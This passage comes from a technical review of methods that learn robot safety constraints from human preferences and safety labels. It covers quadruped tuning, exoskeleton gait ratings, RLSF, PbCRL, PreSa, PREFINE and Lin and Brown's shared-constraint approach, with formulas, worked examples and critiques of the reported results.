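The first is the Bradley-Terry formula with a noise level, $c_p$. In the second, $c_o$ is the noise level for safety labels and $\beta$ is the utility at which behaviour becomes safe, which the researchers set to 0. The program multiplies the probabilities of all the answers and combines the result with its starting assumption to find the most plausible utilities.

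Both kinds of answer therefore change the same number. Methods with a separate reward and cost can represent a run that is fast but dangerous. This method instead treats unsafe behaviour as the bottom of the preference scale, so it cannot represent a person who prefers a run they consider unsafe. Such a preference could easily occur, because Cosner and colleagues meant the preferences to describe performance and the labels to describe safety.

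In the box-carrying example, suppose the labeller prefers the fast crossing but calls it unsafe, and calls the slow one safe. No set of utilities fits all three answers. If the program starts with the same expectations for both crossings and has no other answers, the result depends on the noise levels. When $c_o$ is larger than $c_p$, the fast crossing gets the higher utility and lands on the safe side of the line, so one preference overrides two safety labels. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022), a software toolbox from several of the same researchers, sets $c_o$ higher on the grounds that people's ratings are less reliable than their comparisons.

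### Choosing what to try next

The program picks three settings for each round. To keep the calculation manageable, it considers only settings near a random line through the best one so far, plus those it has already tried. It then discards every setting that fails the test

$$\hat r(A) + \lambda\, s(A) > \beta,$$

where $\hat r(A)$ is the estimated utility and $s(A)$ its standard deviation. With $\lambda$ at −0.5, as in the robot experiments, an estimate has to be more than half a standard deviation above the safety line. A setting with an estimated utility of 0.3 passes if the standard deviation is 0.4 and fails if it is 0.8. The program therefore avoids settings that look unsafe and also settings it knows too little about.

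The program then draws three random guesses at the user's utilities, each consistent with the answers so far, and tries whichever of the remaining settings is best under each guess. It still tries some unsafe settings, and the first three settings are random. Cosner and colleagues accept this because the safety filter is always running, so they regard a setting that a user labels unsafe as undesirable rather than catastrophic.

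The researchers compared the method with a version that lacked the safety component in 50 simulated runs, using an invented utility function. The version with the safety component tried fewer unsafe settings and was almost as accurate at finding the best one. But a computer generated the preference and safety answers under the method's assumption that unsafe settings are always the least preferred, so preferences and safety never conflicted.

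Two related simulations, also with computed answers, help separate the effect of the labels from that of the rule that uses them. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the rule, compared learning with and without the restriction, keeping the labels in both cases. With the restriction, the program made fewer visits to the region it was meant to avoid and predicted preferences about as well. In the other simulation, by Tucker and colleagues, learning improved when labels were added to comparisons, but the program also received more answers, so the improvement may have little to do with the kind of question.

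### From simulation to grass

Learning began in simulation, where the researchers shifted the measured obstacle positions by 10 centimetres to imitate camera errors. It continued on the real robot in a laboratory and then outdoors on grass. The last column of the table shows the result of the speed-limit formula above for each chosen setting.

| Stage | Rounds | Settings tried | Chosen $\alpha$, $\varphi$, $a$, $b$ | $h$ at which the robot must stop, head-on |
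|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 30 | 90 | 3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.015 | 0.37 m |
| Laboratory | 7 | 21 | 4, 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.25 m |
| Outdoors | 3 | 9 | 5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.02 | 0.10 m |

The 120 trials covered less than 1% of the 13,310 possible settings. In simulation, the robot walked between the obstacles using the chosen setting, and Cosner and colleagues report only minor safety violations. The robot also got through with the laboratory setting and with the final setting on grass. The researchers then tried the final setting with other obstacle layouts.

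These are demonstrations, and the paper gives no collision rates or crossing times for the chosen settings. Learning on the real robot stopped when the user was satisfied, so their satisfaction at the end is not independent evidence of success. The paper does not report how many people answered as "the user" or whether they belonged to the research team.

Each new stage produced a bolder setting. By the end, $\alpha$ had reached the highest value the program could choose, so the user might have preferred something bolder still. The move to bolder settings weakened the safety guarantee. Even if the robot knows exactly where the obstacles are, imperfect walking can push $h$ below zero. If the robot's actual velocity differs from the command by up to $\delta$, $h$ is guaranteed to stay at or above $-\delta^2/(4\alpha\varphi)$. With $\delta = 1$, the value the researchers plot, this limit is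 −0.14 for the setting chosen in simulation and −0.50 for the one chosen outdoors.

Cosner and colleagues say in their conclusion that they relaxed the requirements of a provably safe controller and let the user's answers choose the parameters instead. Tucker and colleagues therefore overstated what the experiment did when they later cited it as an example of tuning a robot to a person's liking "while still preserving safety guarantees".

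### Whose safety a rating records

The quadruped had to avoid obstacles, not people, so a "safe" label recorded a user's opinion about the robot and the things around it. The researchers also treated the robot as unsafe when no command could satisfy the filter's condition, which a computer can detect without asking anyone.

The people who rated safety for Li, Tucker and colleagues were inside the machine. Three able-bodied volunteers each tried 40 ways of walking in Atalante, a motorized exoskeleton that moves the wearer's legs. They compared most gaits with the one before and gave every gait one of four grades:

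- **Very bad:** the wearer feels so unsafe or uncomfortable that they never want to repeat the gait.
- **Bad:** the wearer dislikes the gait but doesn't feel unsafe or uncomfortable.
- **Neutral:** the wearer would be willing to try it again.
- **Good:** the wearer would be willing to keep walking this way for a long time.

A four-grade rating can carry up to two bits of information, compared with one bit for a yes/no label or a comparison. The researchers stopped at four grades because a finer scale is harder to use consistently, and they still found the ratings noisy. The lowest grade covers both danger and discomfort, so a program that learns to avoid it may also avoid gaits that are uncomfortable but not dangerous.

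All three wearers disliked gaits with the least pelvis tilt, but they disagreed about step length and duration. The wearer who had never worn an exoskeleton cared most about pelvis pitch, the forward and backward tilt, while the other two cared most about sideways tilt and step duration. Three people are too few to tell whether experience or personal taste explains the difference. A controller tuned to one wearer's grades might feel unsafe to another.

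### Bystanders and passengers

Pandey and colleagues compared larger groups in their battlefield-ambulance experiment, with 30 bystanders and 31 casualties. The robot drove an 11-metre route in three modes: autonomously at 0.3 metres per second, autonomously at 0.75, and by remote control at 0.5. Participants didn't know that a person was controlling the robot in the third mode. Everyone experienced each mode twice, in random order, and filled in a questionnaire after each of the six trials.

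The researchers fitted the personal parameter $\rho$ to ratings of the robot's approach, and took a low value to mean that the person tolerated a nearby robot. The parameter averaged 0.97 for bystanders and 0.29 for casualties. Those averages give safety scores of 0.18 and 0.59, respectively, for a stationary robot one metre away.

The casualties reported feeling less safe than the bystanders did, even though their $\rho$ was lower. They rated the approach 3.85 out of 5 on average, while bystanders rated it 4.29. On a seven-point question about overall safety, the averages were 4.23 and 5.46. The casualties' $\rho$ was probably low because the robot had to come right up to them to collect them. The formula predicts a very low rating at that distance, so even a middling rating produces a low $\rho$. The parameter therefore partly reflects where a person was, as well as how readily they feel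 safe.

The finding that casualties felt less safe with repetition has a similar problem. It is based on the fitted safety score, which fell from 0.88 on the first trial of each mode to 0.83 on the second. But the casualties' own ratings of the approach rose from 3.58 to 4.11. If each person's $\rho$ was the same for both trials, the score can only have fallen because the robot's recorded distance or speed changed. The ratings are more direct evidence, and they suggest that people grew more comfortable.

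Pandey and colleagues also sorted participants by their fitted scores, which gave five groups of bystanders (12, 7, 4, 4 and 2 people) and four groups of casualties (13, 11, 3 and 3). One person in each role fitted no group. The researchers interpret the groups as distinct psychological profiles that a robot could adapt to. This seems premature, since the sorting used a single number per person, several groups are tiny, and two of the bystander groups have nearly the same average score (0.89 and 0.86). The experiment also didn't test adaptation, because $\rho$ stayed at 1 for everyone while the robot was driving and the researchers calculated each person's value afterwards.

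## Turning separate safety answers into a limit on the policy

The program that tuned the quadruped combined preferences and safety labels into one number. Other methods train a reward model on preferences about the task and a separate cost model on safety answers, then require the policy to keep the learned cost within a limit.

Recent robot studies compare their methods with *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a method for language models. It learns from separate human comparisons of replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, plus a safe-or-unsafe label for each reply. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* argues that this approach is harder to apply to robots because a robot makes hundreds of decisions in a row, whereas a chatbot's reply counts as one, and small errors in the reward and cost models add up over a run.

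### Why comparisons cannot place a limit

Suppose a cost model gives three clips total costs of 1, 3 and 6, and the limit is 4. The first two clips are acceptable and the third is not. A second model adds 10 to every total, which puts all three clips over the limit. Comparisons cannot tell the two models apart, because the added constant $k$ cancels:

$$P(A \text{ is safer than } B) = \sigma\big([\hat C(B)+k]-[\hat C(A)+k]\big) = \sigma\big(\hat C(B)-\hat C(A)\big).$$

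A yes/no answer does distinguish the two models. The middle clip's cost is 1 below the limit in the first model and 9 above it in the second. The first model therefore assigns a probability of 0.73 to the labeller calling that clip safe, while the second assigns about 0.0001.

The limit can come from the labels or from the designer. Li and colleagues train their cost model so that the limit falls at zero, and nobody has to choose a number. In other methods, the designer sets a number, such as 40 unsafe steps per run, and the labels are used only to learn which steps are unsafe. A stop signal also marks a boundary.

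A label on a single run still gives little information about how often a policy may produce such runs. If half of a policy's runs cost 0 and half cost 38, the average is 19, which satisfies a limit of 20. A labeller applying the same limit to each run would call half of them unsafe.

### How a multiplier enforces the limit

The usual way to enforce a limit is to subtract cost from reward with a weight $\lambda$, as in a fixed penalty, but to keep adjusting the weight during training. This weight is called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the program compares the policy's average cost $J^C$ with the limit $d$:

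$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J^C - d)\},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Take $\lambda = 0.50$, $\eta = 0.01$ and a limit of 20. If the average cost is 27, $\lambda$ rises to 0.57, and the policy next trains to maximise $J^R - 0.57\,J^C$. If the cost then drops to 18, $\lambda$ falls to 0.55. When the cost stays below the limit for long enough, $\lambda$ reaches zero and the policy pursues reward alone.

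In the box-carrying example, the robot takes the fast crossing when the penalty per near miss, $\lambda$, is below 0.6 and the slow one when it is above. Suppose the limit is one near miss per two trips, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ starts at 0.52. The fast crossing causes one near miss per trip, and the limit is 0.5, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.57 and then to 0.62. The robot switches to the slow crossing, which causes none, and $\lambda$ returns to 0.57. From then on the robot alternates between the two crossings, and its average number of near misses per trip equals the limit.

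Most of these studies pair this update with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, in a combination known as PPO-Lagrangian. When the cost is learned from people's answers, $J^C$ is only the cost model's estimate. If the model estimates the average cost at 20 when it is really 27, the multiplier stops rising too early.

### Learning which moments are unsafe

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses safety labels without preferences. Its method, RLSF, takes the task reward and the cost limit as given and learns only the cost. The labeller watches a run in segments and marks a segment unsafe if any moment in it is unsafe. The cost model must then estimate which moments in the segment were unsafe.

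A natural starting point is to say that a segment is safe only if all of its steps are safe, and to multiply their probabilities together. This breaks down for long segments. If each of 500 steps has a 0.99 chance of being safe, the product is 0.007, and training becomes unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its segment and train a classifier on the steps. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a step is

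$$p(\text{step is safe}) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ count how often that step occurs in safe and unsafe segments. A step costs 1 if the estimate is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

This rule is biased towards caution. Suppose a harmless stretch of floor near an obstacle appears in 40 safe segments and 60 unsafe ones. The estimate is 0.4, so crossing it counts as unsafe. If the labels are correct, the rule never counts a truly unsafe step as safe, because such a step never appears in a safe segment. A policy that meets the limit on learned cost therefore also meets it on true cost, provided the labels cover every situation. With human labellers, the guarantee would fail for any hazard they miss more often than they notice.

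Overcautious errors can also last longer than incautious ones. If the model wrongly marks a region as safe, the policy goes there and the next labels correct the error. But the policy avoids regions wrongly marked as unsafe, so the labeller never sees the clips that would correct the mistake. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this loop is one reason their policies became too conservative when the program kept only recent labels.

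A script gave all the answers by reading the simulator's true cost. In tasks that limit a robot's position or speed, each label covered a whole run of 500 or 1,000 steps, and the method used about 650 to 4,200 labels per task. The program kept this number down by requesting labels only for runs with enough unfamiliar situations.

The tasks with obstacles needed far more labels. Contact with an obstacle is brief, so a label on a whole run gives little information about which steps were unsafe, and the researchers had the script label every step. In Point Goal, where a simple robot has to reach a target without hitting anything, the script labelled 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps each. A person who took one second per label would need about 2,200 hours to produce those 7.9 million labels. A person could mark only the unsafe moments, but would still have to watch every run.

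Learning the cost from labels instead of knowing it lowered the policy's return by an amount that varied by task. In Point Goal, RLSF earned an average return of 24.7 at a cost of 35.1, within the limit of 40. PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost earned 26.2 at a cost of 34.2. RLSF's return was lower than PPO-Lagrangian's by 6% on the walking robot Walker2d, 24% on the running robot HalfCheetah and 55% on a box-pushing task. These gaps are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers compared RLSF's average over six training runs with PPO-Lagrangian's best single run.

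Designers can reuse a separate cost model. Chirra and colleagues used the cost learned with the simple robot to train a simulated four-legged one, without new labels. On the Goal task, the four-legged robot earned a return of 1.20 with the transferred cost and 1.45 with the true cost. Its average cost was 37.3 with the transferred cost, within the limit of 40, and 40.9 with the true one. The transfer worked because the researchers had left the robot's own motion out of the model's inputs, so its predictions depended only on the surroundings.

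### Rare, severe costs

RLSF tends to overestimate cost. A Bradley-Terry cost model underestimates it if true costs have a long tail, as Li and colleagues expect. They checked this by sampling 5,000 runs of the Goal task. The true costs had a long tail and averaged above the limit, while the Bradley-Terry model's costs were roughly symmetric and averaged below it.

PPO-BT, the method Li and colleagues use for comparison, adapts Safe RLHF for robots and shows the effect on a policy. At the end of training on Goal, its learned cost was 0.12, almost exactly at the limit of zero, but its true cost was 27.0, above the true limit of 20. Good classification did not prevent this kind of failure. On the harder Button task, PPO-BT's cost model was slightly more accurate than the one Li and colleagues propose (82% against 80%), yet only PPO-BT's policy went well over the limit.

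Their method, PbCRL, trains a cost model on safety comparisons and yes/no safety labels, with two additions. The first, called a dead zone, changes the loss for clips that the labeller calls unsafe:

$$-\ln \sigma\big(\hat C(A)\big) \quad \text{becomes} \quad -\ln \sigma\big(\hat C(A) - \delta\big).$$

To get a low loss, the model now has to give unsafe clips a cost well above $\delta$ instead of just well above zero. For an unsafe clip with a learned cost of 0.5, the slope of the loss has magnitude 0.38 without the dead zone and 0.62 with $\delta = 1$, so training pushes the cost up harder.

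Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone leaves every unsafe clip with a higher cost at every stage of training, and conclude that it gives the costs a heavier tail. But their proof also implies that the dead zone adds at most $\delta$ to any clip's cost. Under its update rule, the learned cost minus $\delta$ follows the original rule from a starting point $\delta$ lower, so it never exceeds the cost learned without the dead zone. When $\delta = 1$, clips with true costs of 2 and 20 can each gain up to 1. This raises the average cost, which the limit depends on, but need not make the tail heavier. The proof also treats each clip's cost as independent, although changing a neural network alters the costs of many clips at once.

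The experiments give better evidence that the dead zone helps. The learned distribution of costs on Goal was closest to the true one with $\delta = 1$. Setting $\delta$ to 0.1 had little effect, and setting it to 2 made the policy too cautious.

The second addition, a signal-to-noise term, encourages the model to spread its costs out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SNR}} = -\zeta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat C)}{H}.$$

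Here $\mathrm{Var}(\hat C)$ is the variance of the learned costs in a batch of clips, $H$ is the entropy of the preference labels and $\zeta$ is a weight. If the model gives nearly the same cost to everything, the policy gets little guidance about what to avoid. On Goal, the term raised the final return from 20.7 to 23.4 at almost the same cost. It also reduced the cost halfway through training from 24.8 to 18.4. The weight needs careful tuning, because a value ten times larger cut the final return to 6.5.

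### What PbCRL gained and gave up

The researchers used a budget of 20,000 simulated answers for each task. For PbCRL, the program collected 18,000 before training the policy and 2,000 during training. Each cell in the table gives the average return, then the average true cost, over five training runs. In the first three tasks, cost counts steps above a speed limit, and in the last three it counts collisions.

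| Task (limit) | PPO-Lagrangian, true cost | PbCRL | RLSF | PPO-BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2,619 / 4.82 | 2,367 / 4.66 | 2,084 / 3.26 | 2,494 / 5.58 |
| Walker2d (5) | 3,057 / 4.88 | 2,659 / 4.62 | 2,415 / 3.66 | 2,807 / 4.91 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5,876 / 5.03 | 5,247 / 4.85 | 4,816 / 4.05 | 5,948 / 5.89 |
| Goal (20) | 23.50 / 20.70 | 23.41 / 18.50 | 5.78 / 8.20 | 24.26 / 26.97 |
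| Push (35) | 4.77 / 36.17 | 3.20 / 34.86 | 1.07 / 20.05 | 4.09 / 41.85 |
| Button (40) | 8.96 / 38.25 | 8.73 / 37.51 | −2.01 / 4.26 | 9.01 / 50.78 |

PbCRL's average cost was within the limit on all six tasks. Its return was 3% to 22% lower than PPO-BT's, and its cost was 6% to 31% lower. The trade-off was best on Goal and Button, where cost fell by more than a quarter and return by about 3%. On Walker2d, PPO-BT also met the limit and had a higher return. The differences in cost on the speed-limit tasks are small compared with the spread between training runs; on HalfCheetah, PPO-BT's cost was 5.58 ± 2.14 against a limit of 5.

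RLSF did much worse here than in its own paper, where it nearly matched PPO-Lagrangian on the same kind of Goal task. Li and colleagues attribute its low returns to learning from labels on long stretches of behaviour, which makes it overestimate cost. Chirra and colleagues had found the same weakness and avoided it by labelling every step. The comparison therefore suggests that PbCRL makes better use of coarse labels, but leaves open whether it would still beat RLSF if RLSF had the detailed labels it was designed for.

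PbCRL also had help that a real project would lack. Its first 18,000 answers were about runs by a PPO-Lagrangian agent that had trained on the true cost, so the clips showed a robot that had already learned what to avoid. The last 2,000 answers were about the new policy's own runs. Without them, the average cost on Goal was 22.7, over the limit of 20.

How much a limit reduces return depends heavily on where it is set. Lowering the limit on Push from 35 to 20 cut PPO-Lagrangian's return from 4.77 to 1.81, even though the algorithm had access to the true cost. Raising the limit on Walker2d from 5 to 20 increased return by less than 1%. With PbCRL, the labellers set this limit through their yes/no answers, probably without knowing how much a slightly stricter standard would reduce performance.

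Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the answers contain no noise or inconsistency. The only human labels in their experiments came from the Safe RLHF dataset, which they used for a preliminary test on a language model.

### Training the policy without a cost model

Training a policy directly on the answers avoids the errors that build up in separate reward and cost models. PreSa, the method in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, does this. It needs a fixed collection of recorded runs, preferences between clips based on the task alone, and a safe-or-unsafe label for each clip.

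PreSa first trains a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to imitate all the recorded clips. It then scores a clip by how much more likely the new policy $\pi$ is than the reference to take the clip's actions:

$$\psi(A) = \beta \sum_t \gamma^t \ln \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $a_t$ is the action taken in situation $s_t$, $\gamma$ discounts later steps and $\beta$ sets the scale. Let $z$ be the average score across clips. The policy's implied probability that clip A is safe is $\sigma(\psi(A) - z)$. With $\beta = \gamma = 1$ and $z = 0$, a three-step clip whose actions have all become twice as likely has an 8/9 probability of being safe. If the labeller called that clip unsafe, the probability of the correct label is only 1/9, and training makes those actions less likely.

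The full objective fits the preferences subject to a minimum $q$ on the average probability of the correct safety label:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln P_\pi(A \succ B)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[p_\pi(\text{correct safety label})\big] \ge q.$$

The preference probability $P_\pi$ uses the same kind of score in the Bradley-Terry formula. A multiplier enforces the constraint, as with a cost limit, but $q$ controls how well the policy separates the recorded safe clips from the unsafe ones, not how much danger the robot gets into when it acts.

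A lemma in the paper shows that with enough data, the average probability of a correct label on the recorded clips will be close to the average on new clips from the same source. The researchers conclude that a policy that looks safe on the data will stay safe when deployed. But the lemma doesn't cover the clips a deployed policy produces, which can differ from the recorded ones, and this weakens the conclusion.

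For the main experiments, a program used the recorded rewards and costs to label 10,000 pairs of clips per task. The table shows average results for 17 representative tasks from three simulators. Each cell gives the reward, scaled between the lowest and highest in the benchmark, then the cost, scaled so that 1 is the limit.

| Simulator | PreSa | Separate reward and cost models | Imitating only safe runs |
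|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 0.22 / 0.78 | 0.24 / 1.50 | 0.27 / 0.63 |
| BulletGym | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 1.71 | 0.41 / 0.86 |
| MetaDrive | 0.27 / 0.44 | 0.39 / 1.28 | 0.20 / 1.20 |

PreSa met the limit on 14 of the 17 tasks, while an adaptation of Safe RLHF with separate models met it on at most five. In BulletGym, PreSa earned about half as much reward as that method and used less than a third of the permitted cost, so it was probably more cautious than necessary.

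The last column shows a simpler method, a policy that just imitated the safe runs. In SafetyGym and BulletGym, it earned more reward than PreSa and still met the limit on average. The researchers group it with methods that have access to true rewards and costs, but it only needs to know which runs are safe. A person could provide that by labeling every run in the collection.

Designers can adjust PreSa's caution by changing $q$. On a task with a rolling ball, raising this minimum from 0.55 to 0.65 cut the cost from 1.94 to 0.43 and the reward from 0.35 to 0.22. Raising it to 0.95 cut the cost further to 0.09 and the reward to 0.19. On a task with a drone, the cost fell below the limit only at 0.95, but the reward dropped by just a tenth.

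### Making an existing policy safer

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy that already does its task well but takes risks, and trains it further on a small set of safe runs and a smaller set of unsafe ones. The method adapts direct preference optimization, a technique for training language models that makes a preferred reply more likely than a rejected reply to the same prompt.

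Two recorded robot runs rarely pass through exactly the same situation, so there is usually no second action to compare. PREFINE creates one by sampling from the current policy. At each step $s$ of a safe run, the recorded action is the preferred one, $a^+$, and the sampled action is the rejected one, $a^-$. In an unsafe run, the roles are reversed. The method then computes

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)},$$

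where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original policy. The loss is $-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ for steps from unsafe runs, and $-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta) - \kappa \ln \pi(a^+ \mid s)$ for steps from safe ones. The extra term, with weight $\kappa$, makes the policy imitate the safe runs directly. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed it.

The weak point is that nobody has judged the sampled action. If a driving policy has already learned to brake before a bend, the sampled action in a safe run may also be to brake, yet the method treats it as the worse choice. Verma and colleagues report that contradictory labels fell during training from about 70% to 62% of comparisons on one task and from 54% to 38% on another. These figures are hard to interpret because they count cases where the recorded and sampled behaviour differ in safety, and a useful comparison would also show such a difference.

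Across 12 simulated tasks, the paper reports 60% to 92% fewer violations and catastrophic failures while keeping the original level of reward. The safe and unsafe sets came from a benchmark's recorded costs, so no person labelled anything. The program uses the cost limit only to sort the runs. The loss doesn't compare the new policy's average cost with the limit, so a policy with 60% fewer violations could still exceed it. Verma and colleagues say they prioritised keeping the reward over minimising cost.

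### Separate answers against general preferences from people

PreSa's researchers also ran a test with human labellers that more directly addresses whether asking about safety improves a robot. They recorded clips of simulated cars crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. For each pair of clips, people judged in separate sessions which car did the task better, whether each clip was safe, and which clip was better overall. The researchers trained PreSa on the task and safety answers, and trained its preference half alone on the overall preferences.

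People then judged the trained drivers without knowing which method had produced each run. They called 87% of PreSa's runs safe at the intersection, compared with 80% for the driver trained on overall preferences. For the U-turn, the figures were 83% and 73%. The judges also rated PreSa's driver better at completing both tasks, so its safety gains did not appear to reduce performance.

Both drivers learned from the same clips, so different training clips can't explain the differences in safety. But those differences are small. The researchers did ten evaluation runs per method for each of three training runs. If that means 30 evaluation runs per task, the methods differ by two runs at the intersection and three for the U-turn. The judges' labels also measure how safe the driving looked, which may differ from how often the cars crashed.

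PreSa also received more information. Each pair of clips gave it one preference and two safety labels, while the other driver got only the preference. The safety labels came with a constraint that the other method lacked. Training the other driver on three times as many overall preferences would show how much of the gain came from having more answers.

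## Learning shared safety rules from people who were never asked about safety

PreSa needed two safety answers for every pair of clips. Lin and Brown argue that ordinary preferences may be enough if they come from people with different goals. These people disagree about where a robot should go but agree that it shouldn't hurt anyone on the way, so a learning method can look for what their preferences have in common. In simulation, policies trained this way had about 97% less safety cost than policies trained on the task reward alone. However, all the preferences came from a program that assumed a shared safety rule.

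Researchers had already looked for shared rules in demonstrations. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) gives the example of an accident scene that a self-driving car must avoid wherever it is going. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) infers that a behaviour is forbidden when experts on several tasks avoid it even though it would have earned them more reward. That method requires the reward for each task, whereas Lin and Brown's can be used without knowing what any labeller wanted.

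### The shared penalty

Lin and Brown split each labeller's reward into a personal part and a shared part:

$$r(s,a,z) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a), \qquad r_{\text{share}}(s,a) = \begin{cases} -K & \text{if the step is unsafe,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action and $z$ is the labeller's hidden goal. The cost is binary, so brushing a wall and hitting a person carry the same penalty, $K$. Every labeller applies this penalty to the same steps.

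Lin and Brown prove that a reward model trained on the whole crowd's answers will rank every safe clip above every unsafe one. The proof assumes that $K$ is more than $2L$ times the largest personal reward for a single step, where $L$ is the number of steps in a clip.

The experiments didn't meet this condition. In a navigation task called Reach, clips have 16 steps and the robot earns 1 for each step at its target, so $K$ would have to exceed 32. The researchers set $K$ to 10 because larger penalties made it harder for their simulated agents to explore. A clip with eleven steps at the target and one unsafe step therefore scores 1, which is higher than the score of a safe clip that never reaches the target. The method still succeeded, which suggests that it can work with some departure from the theorem's condition.

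### When one labeller supplies most of the answers

The obvious way to reuse the crowd's preferences is to fit one reward model, $\hat r$, to all of them and add it to the reward for a new task:

$$r'_{\text{new}} = (1-\omega)\,r_{\text{new}} + \omega\,\hat r.$$

The weight $\omega$ sets how much the crowd's preferences count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled answers ranks clips by their Borda count. A clip's Borda count is its average probability of winning against each clip in the set, counting a comparison with itself as one half. A labeller who gives more answers has more influence on that average.

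In an invented example of the problem, a robot delivers parcels to a left or a right bench, either along a safe aisle or by a shortcut through a forklift lane. Ann wants parcels on the left and Ben wants them on the right, but both prefer any trip that avoids the lane to any trip that enters it. The new task is to deliver to the right bench. Its reward depends only on speed, so the shortcut earns 1 and the aisle earns 0.25.

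| Trip | Ann's rank | Ben's rank | Borda count, equal shares | Borda count, Ann 10 : Ben 1 | New task's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, by the aisle | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Right, by the aisle | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Left, through the lane | 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Right, through the lane | 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1 |

Both safe trips outrank both dangerous ones regardless of Ann's share of the answers, as the theorem predicts. Suppose the learned reward equals the Borda count, an approximation Lin and Brown use in one of their proofs. If Ann and Ben supply equally many answers, the robot takes the aisle to the right bench at any $\omega$ between 0.6 and 1. If Ann supplies ten times as many as Ben, no $\omega$ produces that trip. The robot drives through the forklift lane when $\omega$ is below about 0.59 and delivers safely to the wrong bench when it is above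 that.

Lin and Brown prove that one labeller's ranking takes over completely once that labeller's share of the data exceeds

$$\frac{|\mathcal T| - 1}{N + |\mathcal T|}.$$

Here $|\mathcal T|$ is the number of clips, and $N$ is the smallest number of clips this labeller places between any two clips whose order people disagree on. In the example $N$ is 0, so the threshold is 75%, which Ann's 91% share exceeds. With 1,000 clips and $N = 0$, the threshold would be 99.9%, so this theorem rarely guarantees a complete takeover in a large dataset. A smaller share can still bias the reward towards one person's goal.

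### Combining safe skills

Lin and Brown's alternative has two levels. At the lower level, a neural network called an encoder summarises 16 comparisons by one labeller as a code of four numbers. The encoder gets no other information about what the labeller wanted. The reward model takes the code as an extra input, so it can score the left bench higher for Ann and the right bench higher for Ben. A policy that also takes the code as input learns a range of skills, such as delivering left or delivering right. Since Ann and Ben both avoid the forklift lane, both skills should avoid it too.

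At the upper level, a controller learns the new task. It picks a code at each step, and the lower policy, now fixed, turns that code into an action. The controller's only reward comes from the new task, but an extra term in its training favours codes that are common under the encoder, because an unusual code could produce behaviour that no labeller approved. In the example, the controller would pick the skill learned from Ben's answers, even though he gave only one in eleven of the answers. It can also combine skills to reach a goal that no labeller had.

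The method has two versions. Safe-VPL trains the skills by reinforcement learning on the learned rewards, while Safe-CPL fits them directly to the preferences.

If every skill is optimal under its learned reward, no skill takes an unsafe step, and neither does any sequence of skills. For imperfect skills, Lin and Brown bound the expected number of violations by $m\delta/K$, where $m$ is the number of skill segments in a run and $\delta$ is the most that any skill falls short of optimal. With $K = 10$, $\delta = 2$ and five segments, the bound is one violation. But the controller may switch skills at every step, so a run could have 500 segments, which raises the bound to 100.

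### Implicit and explicit safety preferences in simulation

The researchers tested both versions in six simulated environments. In Reach, a ball must reach a target while avoiding six hazards whose positions change with each run. In Run and Circle, a ball must hold a set speed without crossing boundary lines. Ant, Swimmer and HalfCheetah are jointed robots that move in a set direction under a speed limit. The simulated labellers had two or four goals in each environment, such as the four corners of the map in Reach. In every environment except HalfCheetah, the new tasks included goals that no labeller had, such as targets anywhere on the map.

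The main comparison is with safety-only preference learning (SOPL), in which the program compares clips on safety alone. SOPL then adds the reward learned from these comparisons to the new task's reward. A third method, reward combination, does the same with ordinary preferences that mix goals and safety. The oracle is a policy trained with the true safety cost. The table gives average reward, then average cost, over three training runs on recorded data. Reward is scaled so that random actions score 0 and the oracle scores 1, and cost is scaled so that training on the task reward alone scores 1.

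| Environment | Task reward only | SOPL | Reward combination, $\omega = 0.5$ | Safe-VPL | Safe-CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1.04 / 1 | 0.98 / 0.024 | 0.83 / 0.101 | 0.98 / 0.166 | 0.98 / 0.069 |
| Run | 1.00 / 1 | 0.99 / 0 | 1.00 / 0 | 0.95 / 0 | 0.97 / 0 |
| Circle | 1.27 / 1 | 1.04 / 0 | 1.09 / 0 | 0.90 / 0 | 0.91 / 0 |
| Ant | 1.23 / 1 | 0.98 / 0.007 | 0.77 / 0.078 | 0.90 / 0.001 | 0.76 / 0.007 |
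| Swimmer | 2.39 / 1 | 1.34 / 0.014 | 0.83 / 0 | 0.88 / 0.001 | 0.99 / 0.005 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.85 / 1 | 0.93 / 0.014 | 0.44 / 0.107 | 0.96 / 0.004 | 0.92 / 0.018 |
| Average | 1.46 / 1 | 1.04 / 0.01 | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.93 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.02 |

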